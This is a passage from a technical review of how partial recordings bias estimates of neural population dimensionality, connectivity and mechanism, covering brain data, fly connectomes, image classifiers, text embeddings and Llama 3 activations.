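where γ is the true participation ratio, γ_naive is the uncorrected estimate, P is the number of inputs and Q is the number of observed units. If the true value is 50 and an experimenter records 100 neurons over 200 stimuli, the right-hand side is 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.035. The estimate is therefore about 29.

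The missing dimensions result from how the participation ratio counts pairs of neurons. When all neurons have the same variance, the ratio is 1 divided by the average squared correlation over all ordered pairs, including each neuron paired with itself. In a very large population with a participation ratio of 50, that average is 0.02, and the self-pairs are too rare to matter. In a sample of 100 neurons, 100 of the 10,000 ordered pairs are self-pairs, with a correlation of exactly 1. They raise the average by about 0.01, which lowers the participation ratio.

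The rest comes from the limited number of stimuli. Over 200 stimuli, two unrelated neurons will show some correlation by chance, and the square of that correlation averages about 1/200, or 0.005. This error has a similar origin, because squaring a correlation multiplies contributions from pairs of stimuli, and one in every 200 pairs is a stimulus paired with itself.

The correction leaves out all terms that pair a neuron or a stimulus with itself, a procedure that Chun and colleagues call averaging over unequal indices. Summing the remaining terms one by one would be slow, so they compute the full sums and subtract the excluded terms. For large datasets, this takes about as long as the uncorrected calculation. A small bias remains because the participation ratio is a fraction, and the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not exactly unbiased.

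If the experimenter shows each stimulus twice, the method can also remove noise by multiplying a response from the first showing by one from the second, so that independent noise cancels on average. If the recording contains too many neurons of some type, the experimenter can give those neurons less weight. This requires knowing how common each type is in the whole region, and weighting cannot make up for a type that the recording missed entirely.

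Chun and colleagues first tested the correction on noisy artificial data with a true dimensionality of 50. They varied the number of stimuli while keeping the number of neurons at 100, and varied the number of neurons while keeping the number of stimuli at 200. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50, except for a small error in the smallest samples.

They then used four sets of brain recordings made while animals or people looked at natural images: single neurons in mouse visual cortex, electrode signals from two visual areas in macaques, and brain scans of human visual cortex. The true dimensionality is unknown, so they checked whether estimates from part of each dataset agreed with the estimate from all of it. The uncorrected estimate changed with both the number of units and the number of images. When they corrected only for missing units or only for missing images, the estimate still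 changed with the number of the other. When they corrected for both, it hardly changed.

This consistency is good evidence that the correction removes the effect of sample size. It can't show that the recorded units represent the whole region, because every subset came from the same recording.

Under this rule, the uncorrected estimate should grow almost linearly with the number of neurons when the sample is much smaller than the dimensionality. If the true value is 100, the estimate is about 5 from 5 neurons and 9 from 10, even with unlimited stimuli. The nearly linear growth in the early result from rats is therefore weak evidence about whether growth continues. The rule assumes that all units vary by similar amounts. When variances are unequal, Dahmen and colleagues' formula replaces the term 1/Q with (1 + v²)/Q, so if v² is 3, an experimenter needs four times as many neurons to keep the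 bias equally small.

### Llama 3, where inputs are scarce

In the Llama 3 measurement mentioned at the start, Chun and colleagues could read every unit but had only 483 sentences in each of nine languages, taken from a translation dataset. They used the activations at each sentence's last token. In the model's last layer, correcting only for inputs worked as well as the full correction.

With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the rule's input term is 1/48, or 0.021, while its unit term is 1/4,096, or 0.0002. If the true participation ratio were 50, reading all 4,096 coordinates on those 48 sentences would give an estimate of about 24. Reading a random tenth of the coordinates on all 483 sentences would give about 41, provided the coordinates vary by similar amounts. An observer with few sentences therefore gains more from adding sentences than from adding units.

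Chun and colleagues also measured dimensionality in each layer, using a tenth of the sentences. It rose towards the middle layers and then fell, as other researchers had found. The uncorrected estimate followed the same overall pattern, so it may be good enough for a rough comparison between layers, but the corrected estimate revealed finer differences. Even an accurate estimate applies only to the inputs used, here sentences from a translation dataset, just as the dimensionality of a monkey's motor cortex during reaching depends on the complexity of the task.

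### Random networks with the same dimensionality

Researchers have often taken low dimensionality as a sign that a circuit has special wiring for its task. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, tested whether random wiring could also produce it. In their model, every connection strength is random, and each behavioural context adds a random constant input to each neuron. They compared the model's dimensionality with that of recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching in eight directions, the task that Gao and colleagues analysed.

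The random network produced dimensionalities as low as those measured in the monkeys when the time window was longer than the activity's correlation time. It did not match the data over shorter windows, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this mismatch to details of single neurons that they left out of the model.

The agreement is weak evidence for random wiring, however, because the recordings were so short. For a window of length T and activity with a correlation time τ, the theory gives approximately

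1/D_T ≈ 1/D_∞ + τ/T

where D_T is the measured dimensionality and D_∞ is the value in an endless recording. This is the same kind of rule as Chun and colleagues', with T/τ as the effective number of inputs. A reach lasts about a second and τ is about a tenth of a second, so T/τ is about 10. A network with a long-run dimensionality of 50 would appear to have 8.3 dimensions, and one with 500 would appear to have 9.8. Over 100 seconds of unchanging behaviour, the same networks would show about 48 and 333, but few behaviours stay constant for that long.

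The covariance spectrum isn't decisive either. Pachitariu and colleagues found that spectra from mouse brains resembled those of a network with random connections, as long as each connection was equally strong in both directions and the overall strength was close to the point where activity becomes unstable. In a 2025 summary, they put the power-law exponent at 0.7 to 0.85 in visual cortex and in brain-wide recordings. In one part of the hippocampus it was about 0.5 and did not change when they shuffled the data, which suggests that neurons there are nearly independent.

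An experimenter can therefore measure dimensionality accurately and still learn little about how the neurons are connected. Zhao and colleagues advise reporting dimensionality over several window lengths, together with the correlation time, and they propose two measurements that depend more on wiring. The first tracks the dimensionality of the fluctuations as the strength of the input to a circuit changes. In their random network, it rises by about half and then falls. The second compares the directions in which activity fluctuates in two behavioural contexts. In the model, these directions can differ greatly even when the average activity is similar. A circuit that departed from these predictions would have some organisation beyond random wiring.

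## Filling in unrecorded neurons from time series and a known wiring diagram

An experimenter needs more than summary measures such as dimensionality to work out what a particular unrecorded neuron was doing or which neurons are connected. The past activity of the recorded neurons may provide some of the missing information, because unrecorded neurons affect it. A map of the network's connections can provide more.

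### One neuron and its past

A network often settles into a limited set of states, called its attractor. Levina and colleagues explain that, for chaotic systems without randomness, Takens's embedding theorem shows that the past 2D + 1 observations of a single unit are enough to reconstruct a map of an attractor with D dimensions. For example, 21 observations are enough for an attractor with 10 dimensions, however many neurons the network has.

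A simple case shows how one neuron's past can reveal another neuron. Suppose a hidden neuron y feeds a recorded neuron x, with a connection of strength w:

x(t + 1) = 0.5 · x(t) + w · y(t)

An observer who knows this rule can rearrange it to get

y(t) = (x(t + 1) − 0.5 · x(t)) / w

Two successive values of x therefore give the hidden value exactly. Takens's theorem doesn't require the observer to know the rule, but it gives only a distorted copy of the attractor. Each point in the copy stands for one state of the network, but the observer can't identify the individual hidden neurons from it. The copy is enough to predict the recorded neuron and to estimate some properties of the whole system, such as how quickly similar states diverge.

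The theorem assumes no noise in the measurements or the system. If w is 0.01 in the example, an error of 0.01 in measuring x becomes an error of about 1 in y. Most neurons in a brain influence any given neuron only weakly and indirectly, so a little noise can hide their effects on it. Noise inside the network also means that the same history can lead to different futures.

Outside input also weakens the method. If x receives a signal u(t) from elsewhere, the observer recovers only the sum w · y(t) + u(t) and cannot separate the two parts. The delays would also have to capture whatever produces u, which for a patch of cortex includes the senses and the rest of the brain. Researchers do use delay embedding to make probabilistic predictions about noisy systems, but Levina and colleagues conclude that reconstructing a whole noisy system requires knowing more about the sampled units, including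 how they interact.

### Connections that do not exist

Experimenters often infer connections from the timing of spikes. If neuron B tends to fire just after neuron A, A may excite B. But suppose A and B are unconnected and a hidden neuron C excites both, and C's signal reaches A one time step before it reaches B. C fires in 10 per cent of time steps. A and B each fire with a probability of 50 per cent when C's signal arrives and 5 per cent otherwise.

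B then fires 29 per cent of the time just after A has fired and 7 per cent of the time otherwise. This looks like strong excitation from A to B, and a longer recording would not narrow the gap. Recording C would solve the problem, because B fires half the time when C's signal arrives, whether or not A has fired.

Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2013) showed this in *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem*, using a simulated network of 50 neurons. They chose the connections so that 16 of the neurons were not connected to each other but shared many inputs from the others. When they observed only those 16, for 5 million time steps, they inferred many connections that did not exist.

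Hidden neurons can also relay signals. Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, derived a formula for the effect. The measured connection from one neuron to another is the true connection plus a correction for every path that leads from the first to the second through hidden neurons. If neurons 1 and 2 are recorded and neuron 3 is hidden between them, the formula is

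J_measured = J₁₂ + (J₁₃ · g · J₃₂) / (1 − g · J₃₃)

Here J₁₂ is the strength of the true connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2, and the other subscripts follow the same order. J₃₃ is the effect of neuron 3's own past spikes on itself, and g is how strongly its firing rate responds to input.

Suppose J₁₂ is 0.5, J₁₃ is 1, J₃₂ is −0.8 (an inhibitory connection), g is 0.5 and J₃₃ is zero. The correction is −0.4, so the experimenter measures a connection of 0.1 instead of 0.5. If neurons 1 and 2 had no direct connection, the experimenter would measure −0.4 and conclude that neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2. The timing changes too. Excitation arrives first by the direct route and inhibition follows by the longer one, a pattern that other researchers had measured in real neurons. (The formula does not cover common input, which the theory treats as noise.)

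In large random networks, the corrections are negligible if connection strengths shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of neurons. If the strengths shrink only as 1/√N, which experiments on cultured tissue support, the typical correction can be half as large as the typical true connection. The typical correction is then roughly proportional to √(1 − f), where f is the fraction of neurons recorded. Recording 10 per cent of the network instead of 1 per cent reduces the correction by only about 5 per cent, and halving it requires recording about three-quarters of the network.

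Brinkman and colleagues also simulated a network of 1,000 neurons, with a fifth of the possible connections present, and recorded three of the neurons. Some of the recorded neurons appeared to be connected when they were not. One purely excitatory connection seemed to excite at first and then inhibit, while three others were inferred almost correctly.

An experimenter also cannot simply invert the formula to recover the hidden circuit from the measured connection. Brinkman and colleagues built a second circuit, with two hidden neurons instead of one, that produced almost the same measured connection. Many hidden circuits can fit the same measurements, so the circuit that an inference method returns depends on the method's assumptions.

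### A different subset at every step

Soudry and colleagues address the problem of common input by continually changing which neurons they observe. They call this shotgun sampling, after the method of sequencing DNA from many overlapping fragments. A microscope can switch between neurons quickly, whereas repeatedly moving an electrode array would damage the tissue. In the 50-neuron test, they observed 16 randomly chosen neurons at each step instead of the same 16 throughout. The persistent false connections disappeared, even though the number of observations was the same.

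The method works because it needs only each neuron's average activity and the covariance of each pair, both at the same step and one step apart. It estimates each covariance from the steps when both neurons were in view, so every pair must be in view together many times. Sweeping steadily across the tissue is not enough, because neurons at opposite ends would never be observed together.

| Neurons in the network | Observed at each step | Time steps | Result |
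|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 500,000 | Reasonably accurate strengths |
| 50 | 2 | 500,000 | Mostly correct signs (excitatory or inhibitory) |
| 1,000 | 100 or 200 | 500,000 | Reasonably accurate strengths |

The calculation for 1,000 neurons took less than a minute on a laptop. The recording time is the bigger obstacle. Soudry and colleagues found that it must grow roughly as

T ∝ N / p²

where p is the fraction of the network observed at each step. The fraction enters as a square because a smaller p means fewer measurements, and also because more of each neuron's input goes unseen and acts as noise.

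At 10 milliseconds per step, the 1,000-neuron experiment would last about 83 minutes. By the same rule, observing 1,000 neurons at a time in a network of a million would take about 1,600 years. Knowing how connection probability falls with distance, or which types of neuron are present, reduces the data needed, but in the simulations the reduction was far too small to offset an increase of that size. Some bias also remains if any neurons or outside inputs are never observed, as is likely in opaque tissue.

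### The right activity from the wrong mechanism

Many researchers now train an artificial network to reproduce the recorded activity instead of trying to estimate every connection. They then study how that network works. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on simulated circuits whose mechanism they knew.

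Two of the circuits did the same job, which was to keep a running total of an input signal. One was a line attractor, in which a single pattern of activity excites itself just enough to persist. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern triggers the next, like people passing buckets along a line, and no pattern sustains itself. The eigenvalues of the connection matrix distinguish them. A pattern with eigenvalue λ fades over a time

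τ / |1 − λ|

where τ is the response time of a single neuron. If τ is 10 milliseconds, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.99 lasts about a second. In the chain, every eigenvalue is zero, so no pattern lasts longer than 10 milliseconds on its own, and the memory comes from the length of the chain.

The researchers recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard model with five latent variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recorded activity extremely well. Both also appeared to be line attractors, with the slowest pattern in each lasting more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, but only the first circuit actually was one.

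More data would not have corrected the error. Qian and colleagues analysed a chain driven by random noise, in which an observer records a fixed number of neurons at the far end for an unlimited time. Each neuron gets its input from the one before it, so the first recorded neuron's input is hidden. Far down a long chain, neighbouring neurons have almost the same activity, so the fit can replace the missing input with the neuron's own activity. As the chain gets longer, the strength of this fitted excitatory self-connection approaches 1, which produces the slow pattern that the real chain lacks.

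Finding a line attractor in such a model is therefore weak evidence that the brain contains one. Several groups have used similar models to argue that line attractors underlie the build-up of internal drives or the tracking of rewards. They may be right, since the method can recover a line attractor from 5 per cent of its neurons, but it can also find one when the network is actually a chain. Qian and colleagues found that partial recording of nonlinear networks could also produce false stable states and false rhythms.

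### Adding the wiring

Researchers now have nearly complete connectomes, or maps of the connections between neurons, for the fruit fly's central nervous system. A connectome leaves out much of what determines activity, such as how easily each neuron fires, whereas the owner of an artificial network knows every weight. Still, a connectome removes most of the unknowns. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million connections, but if each neuron has one unknown threshold and one unknown gain, only 2,000 numbers are left to find.

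Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested whether recordings from a few neurons can predict the activity of the rest. They simulated "teacher" networks to stand in for brains and gave a "student" network the same connections as its teacher. They did not give the student the teacher's single-neuron properties, so they adjusted the student's own until it reproduced the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons. They then compared the other neurons in the two networks. Two of the teachers used real fly connectomes, one from the circuit that controls movement in larvae and the other from the system that tracks an adult fly's heading.

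Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the unrecorded ones well above chance. The minimum depended on the dimensionality of the network's dynamics, not its number of neurons. A network of 100,000 neurons would need no more recorded neurons than a network of 1,000 if their dynamics had the same dimensionality. When the student network also had to learn the connections, it could match the activity of the recorded neurons but failed to predict that of the others.

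Gao and colleagues similarly found that the number of neurons needed to recover the geometry of activity depends mainly on the activity's complexity. The task here is harder, because the student has to predict each unrecorded neuron separately. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory also identifies which neurons to record to improve the predictions most.

Knowing what a circuit is for can sometimes replace recordings. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model with the measured connections of 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways. The researchers adjusted the model's unknown properties until it could detect visual motion, without fitting it to recorded activity. Its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity across 26 studies. The paper's analysis suggests this approach is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely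 connected, as they are in brains.

### The smallest set that can do the task

With a complete connectome, researchers can also ask how many neurons a computation needs. This differs from how many an experimenter must record, because the remaining neurons are switched off rather than just unobserved. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) argue in *ApproxBrain* that the number needed depends on the task and the acceptable loss of performance.

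The simulations hold removed neurons at zero and always keep the neurons that receive the stimulus and those that drive the muscles. Performance is scored from 0 to 1. A set of neurons is sufficient if its average score falls by no more than a tolerance ε compared with the intact network, and it fails outright in no more than a permitted fraction of runs. The search for small sets uses some random settings of the model's unknown parameters, and the best candidates are then tested on new ones.

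For fly walking, other researchers had already found a sufficient circuit of 148 neurons, all but three of which were input or output neurons that the rules protect. Mahdavi and colleagues confirmed that the circuit works, with an average loss of 0.017 and no failures in 32 runs. Removing any one of the other three neurons stopped it working. They also tried replacing neuron 1167, one of the three, with neuron 86.

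| Change to the 148-neuron circuit | Average loss | Within 0.05? | Within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | Yes | Yes |
| Add neuron 86 | 0.0004 | Yes | Yes |
| Replace neuron 1167 with neuron 86 | 0.078 | No | Yes |
| Remove neuron 1167 | 0.912 | No | No |

At a tolerance of 0.05, the published circuit is the only sufficient one of its size that was found. At 0.10, there are alternatives, so neuron 1167 is no longer essential. The neurons needed also depend on the task. The smallest circuits found for two different tasks had 155 and 149 neurons. Apart from the protected neurons, the first needed ten and the second four, and only three of these were in both.

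Testing neurons one at a time can miss some that matter, because two neurons may be able to take over for each other, so that only removing both destroys the behaviour. To detect this, Mahdavi and colleagues compare the damage from removing a pair with the total damage from removing each neuron alone. The result also depends on the search method. One of their methods recovered a 148-neuron circuit in five of seven attempts, using fewer than 100 evaluations each time, while another still had 221 neurons after 400 evaluations.

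They also applied the method to a model of the fly's whole central nervous system. The protected neurons alone failed in every run, but adding 93 others produced a sufficient set. However, the tolerance was 0.47, and the average loss was 0.462 on a scale from 0 to 1. All of these numbers come from simulators, and a real fly might need quite different neurons.

### Matching outputs and recovering mechanism

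A sufficient set of neurons can perform a task differently from the intact network. The 148-neuron circuit reportedly keeps the rhythm of walking, but its frequency no longer changes with the strength of the stimulus. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore score success at the task separately from similarity to the original activity. Adding a fourth neuron to the three essential ones wasn't needed for walking, but it made the activity more similar to the original.

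The same gap can exist within a single neuron. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) describes models trained on the current and voltage of a simulated neuron that follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which also contain hidden variables that control the flow of ions. It concludes that a model can recover these variables without having learned the rules that govern them.

Knowing the wiring makes the right mechanism easier to find. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compared two models of a simulated zebrafish brain in which one group of neurons drives another. The model without wiring information largely missed this influence and explained the second group's activity by false connections within that group. The other model was told which neurons in the first group connect to which in the second, but not how strongly. It recovered the signs of these connections and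 the pattern of their strengths.

The researchers then pushed both models into an extreme state and watched them recover. The model without the wiring oscillated when it should not have and settled at the wrong rate, while the model with the wiring closely followed the true circuit. Qian and colleagues likewise recommend disturbing real circuits directly to check for a line attractor. In a line attractor, activity pushed along the line should stay near its new position. In a feedforward chain, the disturbance should travel down the chain and disappear.

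## Random subsets of units in image classifiers and text models

A researcher can hide most of an artificial network's units, reconstruct its behaviour from the rest, and then check the result against the complete network, a check nobody can make with a large brain. Researchers have run such tests on image classifiers since at least 2018, and more recently on text models. A random subset of one layer's units is often nearly as good as the whole layer for assigning a label, but it can be much worse for finer distinctions.

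### Partial recordings of two digit classifiers

The most direct test is in *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks From Many Partial Recordings* (Arani, Triantafillou and Kording, 2019), which trained two networks, tiny by today's standards, to recognise handwritten digits. One had four hidden layers of 128 units each. The other had seven hidden layers, with 512 units in the first, 256 in the next two and 128 in the rest. Both had ten outputs, one per digit, and classified more than 97 per cent of new digits correctly.

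The researchers then treated each network as a brain that they could only partly record. They picked a random subset of the units in one hidden layer and recorded those units' activations and all ten outputs while the network processed images. They repeated this with other random subsets, usually ten in all, and trained a small separate network to predict the outputs from the recorded activations. They filled in each missing value with the unit's average activation, which worked better than a more elaborate method that estimates missing values from the correlations between units.

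The study kept the total number of recorded values roughly constant to mimic the limits of real equipment, so recording twice as many units meant using half as many samples. A shorter conference version, Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2018), reports about 300,000 samples per subset when recording one unit at a time and 2,300 when recording 128.

Under this constraint, recording about 20 per cent of a layer's units at a time (about 26 of 128, or about 100 of 512) predicted the outputs nearly as well as recording the whole layer. Wider layers needed a smaller percentage, as one would expect if the number needed depends more on the task than on the layer's width.

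The experiment is good evidence that an observer need not see all the units at once, but weak evidence that most of them can go unobserved throughout. Although each subset contains only 20 per cent of the layer's units, the ten subsets together cover about 89 per cent, because the chance that a given unit is missing from all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Recording a fifth of the units at a time also allowed about five times as many samples.

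Arani and colleagues also varied the number of subsets from 1 to 27. They could not usefully predict the outputs from one small subset, even for a task as simple as reading digits. Adding subsets generally helped, especially when each was small, and many small subsets could work about as well as a few large ones. An observer who always reads the same few units does not get this benefit. Soudry and colleagues' shotgun sampling also relies on changing which neurons are observed, although its aim is to recover connections.

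Predicting the outputs from a hidden layer is also easier than reconstructing the full input-output map, because the observer only has to cover the activations that digit images produce. Arani and colleagues warn that digits are unusually simple and that harder tasks may need more units. They also used recordings of 172 neurons in a monkey's premotor cortex to predict its hand velocity. The error fell as they added neurons and was still far from levelling off.

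### Two thousand units of VGG16

Kang and colleagues showed that recording few units lowers the scores that compare two networks' geometry. These scores can require far more units than predicting a digit does. In *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization of Mouse Visual Cortex*, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2019) set out to find which layers of VGG16, an image classifier, most resemble areas of the mouse brain. To test the method first, they treated a random sample of units from one VGG16 layer as a brain recording and compared it with every complete layer of the network.

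They compared the networks using two scores. For the first, they made a table for each network showing how similar its responses were to the two images in each pair, then compared the tables. For the second, they kept the 40 strongest directions of activity in each network and measured how closely those directions could be matched.

Small samples scored far below 1, the score for a perfect match, even when compared with their own layer. The scores approached their full values only with about 2,000 units. About 1,000 were enough to identify the sample's layer, because sampling lowered the scores for all layers but largely preserved their order. The results were similar when the sample came from VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG16.

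For images of the size used here, the first layer of VGG16 has about 262,000 units, so 2,000 units are less than 1 per cent of it. Later layers are much smaller, and 2,000 units can be a large fraction of them. The number of units is more informative than the percentage, as in the theory for monkey motor cortex.

Shi and colleagues then applied the method to recordings from mice and found that the visual areas most resembled the middle layers of VGG16. For some groups of neurons they had fewer than 2,000 recorded cells, so they drew 2,000 with replacement, counting some cells more than once. This makes the group sizes comparable, but repeated cells add no information, so those scores could still be too low.

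### Diffused redundancy

The digit experiment did not show how well a single larger random subset works. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, studied this in 30 image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They mostly used the penultimate layer, the last before the outputs. They trained a linear probe on a random subset of the layer's units to classify images from a different dataset, and compared its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the whole layer.

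For example, ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 units in this layer. A probe on a random 20 per cent of them came within 5 per cent of the full probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. Different random subsets of the same size did about equally well. Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy, meaning that almost any sufficiently large part of the layer works nearly as well as the whole.

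They measure it as the fraction of units that an observer can discard at random while keeping a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy. The table instead gives the percentage of units that the observer must keep to reach 90 per cent of the full accuracy, with the approximate number of units in brackets. All five networks were trained on the smaller version of ImageNet. ViT-S/16 is a transformer that processes images.

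| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | Pets (37) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 30% (115) | 20% (77) | 50% (192) | 50% (192) |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% (102) | 10% (51) | 50% (256) | 50% (256) |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% (205) | 10% (205) | 50% (1,024) | 80% (1,638) |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 5% (102) | 5% (102) | 20% (410) | 50% (1,024) |
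| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% (205) | 5% (205) | 20% (819) | 20% (819) |

For CIFAR-10, the number of units needed stays between about 100 and 200, although the widest layer is more than ten times as wide as the narrowest, so the percentage needed mostly reflects the layer's width. These numbers are rough because the researchers tried only certain percentages. But Flowers takes 192 units in the transformer and 1,638 in ResNet50, so the number of units needed for a task can vary widely between networks. Nanda and colleagues suggest that Flowers and CIFAR-100 need more units because they have more categories.

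The 90 per cent threshold is also fairly lenient. If the full probe is right 90 per cent of the time, a probe on the subset passes at 81 per cent, with nearly twice as many errors.

Training on the larger version of ImageNet increased redundancy, and so did training a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input images. Dropout had almost no effect, although it switches off random units during training and might be expected to make a network spread its information more widely. Layer width had a large effect. Redundancy gradually disappeared as ResNet50's penultimate layer got narrower, and a version with eight units needed essentially all of them. Nanda and colleagues conclude that diffused redundancy may be a natural consequence of having a wide layer.

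### Half of a text embedding

A text embedding is a vector that represents a whole piece of text, so a computer can compare texts by comparing their vectors. Search engines use embeddings to find relevant documents, and a small classifier can use them to assign labels. Embeddings are produced by text encoders, which are mostly transformers. Each coordinate of the embedding is one unit.

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted random coordinates from the embeddings of six encoders and tested them on 12 classification datasets and 14 retrieval datasets, where the task is to rank documents by relevance to a query. With half the coordinates removed, the encoders kept at least 95 per cent of their average classification score. Five of the six kept more than 94 per cent of their retrieval score, and the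 sixth, Contriever, kept 87 per cent. Results varied little across ten random choices of coordinates.

The researchers tested three possible explanations. Embeddings may crowd into a narrow cone instead of filling the available space, their coordinates may be strongly correlated, or a few outlier dimensions, with values far larger than the others', may account for most of the performance. None of these predicted how much performance an embedding kept after losing coordinates. For example, one encoder's coordinates became less correlated during training, but the share of performance it kept after losing half of them hardly changed.

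They then removed one coordinate at a time and found that many removals improved the score. In the encoder E5-large, this was true of 430 of the 1,024 coordinates on the classification tasks. These harmful coordinates were spread evenly through the embedding, so random removal discards both helpful and harmful ones, and the effects partly cancel. This explanation is plausible, but removing one coordinate of E5-large changed an average score of about 0.714 by only a few ten-thousandths, so chance differences between test examples could determine whether many coordinates count as harmful.

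### Keeping only the first coordinates

Truncation, which keeps only the first coordinates of a vector, is simpler than random removal. It resembles window sampling because the observer reads one contiguous block. But the order of coordinates in an ordinary embedding is largely arbitrary, so the first hundred should be about as informative as any other hundred.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, confirmed this by finding that truncation and random choices of coordinates gave similar results. They mainly studied encoders that receive an instruction, such as to classify the sentiment of a review, along with the text. Keeping the first quarter of the coordinates lowered performance only slightly across tasks, but keeping fewer had very different effects on different tasks.

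- Classification was the most robust. The encoder gte-Qwen2 has 3,584 coordinates, and keeping eight of them hardly reduced its score. With only two, it scored 76.3, slightly above the 75.7 that E5-large achieved with all 1,024 of its coordinates.
- Clustering, which groups texts by topic, needed more. Keeping 128 coordinates cost gte-Qwen2 about 0.8 points, but cost E5-large about 13.
- Retrieval deteriorated steadily as coordinates disappeared. Even so, gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points with 512 coordinates.
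- Sentence similarity, in which the encoder has to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, also deteriorated steadily.

The instruction specifies the distinction that matters, so the encoder can do much of the classification before it produces the embedding, and two coordinates are then enough to hold the answer. E5-large receives no such instruction, and its classification score fell steadily as coordinates were removed. Results from a probe for something the model was not instructed to distinguish may be closer to those of E5-large.

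Tsukagoshi and Sasano also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where they lie. For gte-Qwen2 it was about 22 with classification instructions and 11 with clustering instructions, but between 32 and 38 for retrieval and sentence similarity. These differences broadly match the performance losses from truncation but can't fully explain them, because clustering had the lowest intrinsic dimension and its performance still fell more than that of classification.

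Some encoders are trained with Matryoshka representation learning so that truncation works well. This method optimizes the model to perform well using only the first 64 coordinates, only the first 128, and so on. Training puts extra information in the first coordinates, so they are not a random sample.

In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) tested how much Matryoshka training helps by training five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they used it. They also compared eight publicly available encoders. In the matched pairs, the ordinary encoders usually did better until about 80 per cent of the coordinates were removed, and Matryoshka training had a clear advantage only beyond that point. Nanda and colleagues found something similar with images. In a ResNet50 with Matryoshka training, a probe using very few units did better with the first units than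 with random ones, but random units soon did about as well as the number increased.

### Reading fewer units and compressing all of them

Random removal and truncation both let the observer ignore the discarded units, whereas principal component analysis (PCA) requires reading the whole layer before compressing it. PCA finds the directions along which activity varies most, and each direction is a weighted sum of all the units. A random projection also mixes all the units, but with random weights. Good results from PCA or random projection show that a layer's information fits into a few numbers, but not that a few units contain it.

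In Nanda and colleagues' experiments on ResNet50, probes on a small random subset of units did worse than probes on the same number of top principal components. Above about 20 per cent of the layer's width, the two performed nearly equally. The researchers infer that a large enough random subset captures roughly as much of the variation as any set of that size could. A simpler possible explanation is that both probes already had all the information the task required.

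Takeshita and colleagues found a similarly small gap between PCA and random removal when they reduced text embeddings to half their size. In classification, PCA did better for all six encoders, by about 2 to 3 percentage points of the original score. In retrieval, PCA did better for four encoders, but random removal did better for the other two, by 10 points for Contriever. They fitted the principal components to a general collection of sentences, and the directions along which those embeddings vary most may not be the ones that matter for a particular search.

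In the theory for motor cortex, single neurons are at best about as good as random projections. Yet Nanda and colleagues found that probes on random units clearly outperformed probes on the same number of random projections. This suggests that the units of a trained network are not arbitrary axes, and that mixing them loses some useful structure. Using the same training settings for every probe may also have contributed, since those settings could suit raw activations better than mixed ones. The advantage of single units may not extend beyond image classifiers, because Takeshita and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison on text embeddings in which random projections were the most consistently effective method tested.

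An observer can also save space by recording each coordinate less precisely. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026) combines this with reducing the number of coordinates, by truncation or PCA, in five text encoders. It stores each remaining coordinate in 1 to 32 bits. After PCA, it applies a random rotation to spread the variance evenly over the coordinates, so that rounding does less damage.

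The table gives the best results for gte-Qwen2 by either method, as a percentage of its original score.

| Share of original storage | Classification | Clustering | Sentence similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5 | 77.6 | 53.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.1% | 100.0 | 98.1 | 87.1 | 52.1 |
| 1% | 100.0 | 100.1 | 100.4 | 96.0 |
| 10% | 100.0 | 100.2 | 100.5 | 99.2 |

In the first row, classification and retrieval both use eight bits per text, which allows only 256 values. That is enough to decide whether a review is positive, but in a large collection many documents will share the same value, so a search cannot tell them apart.

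Most of the best classification scores came from PCA, which reads every coordinate. Truncation did nearly as well with slightly more storage. It kept 99.5 per cent of the classification score with the first 32 coordinates at four bits each, and 96 per cent of the retrieval score with the first 512 at two bits each, both within 1 per cent of the original storage. Nomic, an encoder with only 768 coordinates, kept just 66 per cent of its retrieval score within the same 1 per cent limit, despite Matryoshka training.

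Kisako and colleagues also found that clustering, retrieval and sentence similarity generally benefited more from extra coordinates than from extra precision when the amount of storage was fixed. Recording many of a model's units coarsely might therefore be a better use of storage than recording a few precisely, at least for tasks that depend on fine distinctions.

### Labels, averages and single layers

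Most of the strongest results involve coarse labels. Four of the five classification datasets that Tsukagoshi and Sasano used have only two categories, such as toxic and not toxic. Random guessing scores about 50 per cent when two categories are equally common, so the share of performance kept understates the loss. If a probe's accuracy falls from 90 to 85.5 per cent, it keeps 95 per cent of its score but loses about 11 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

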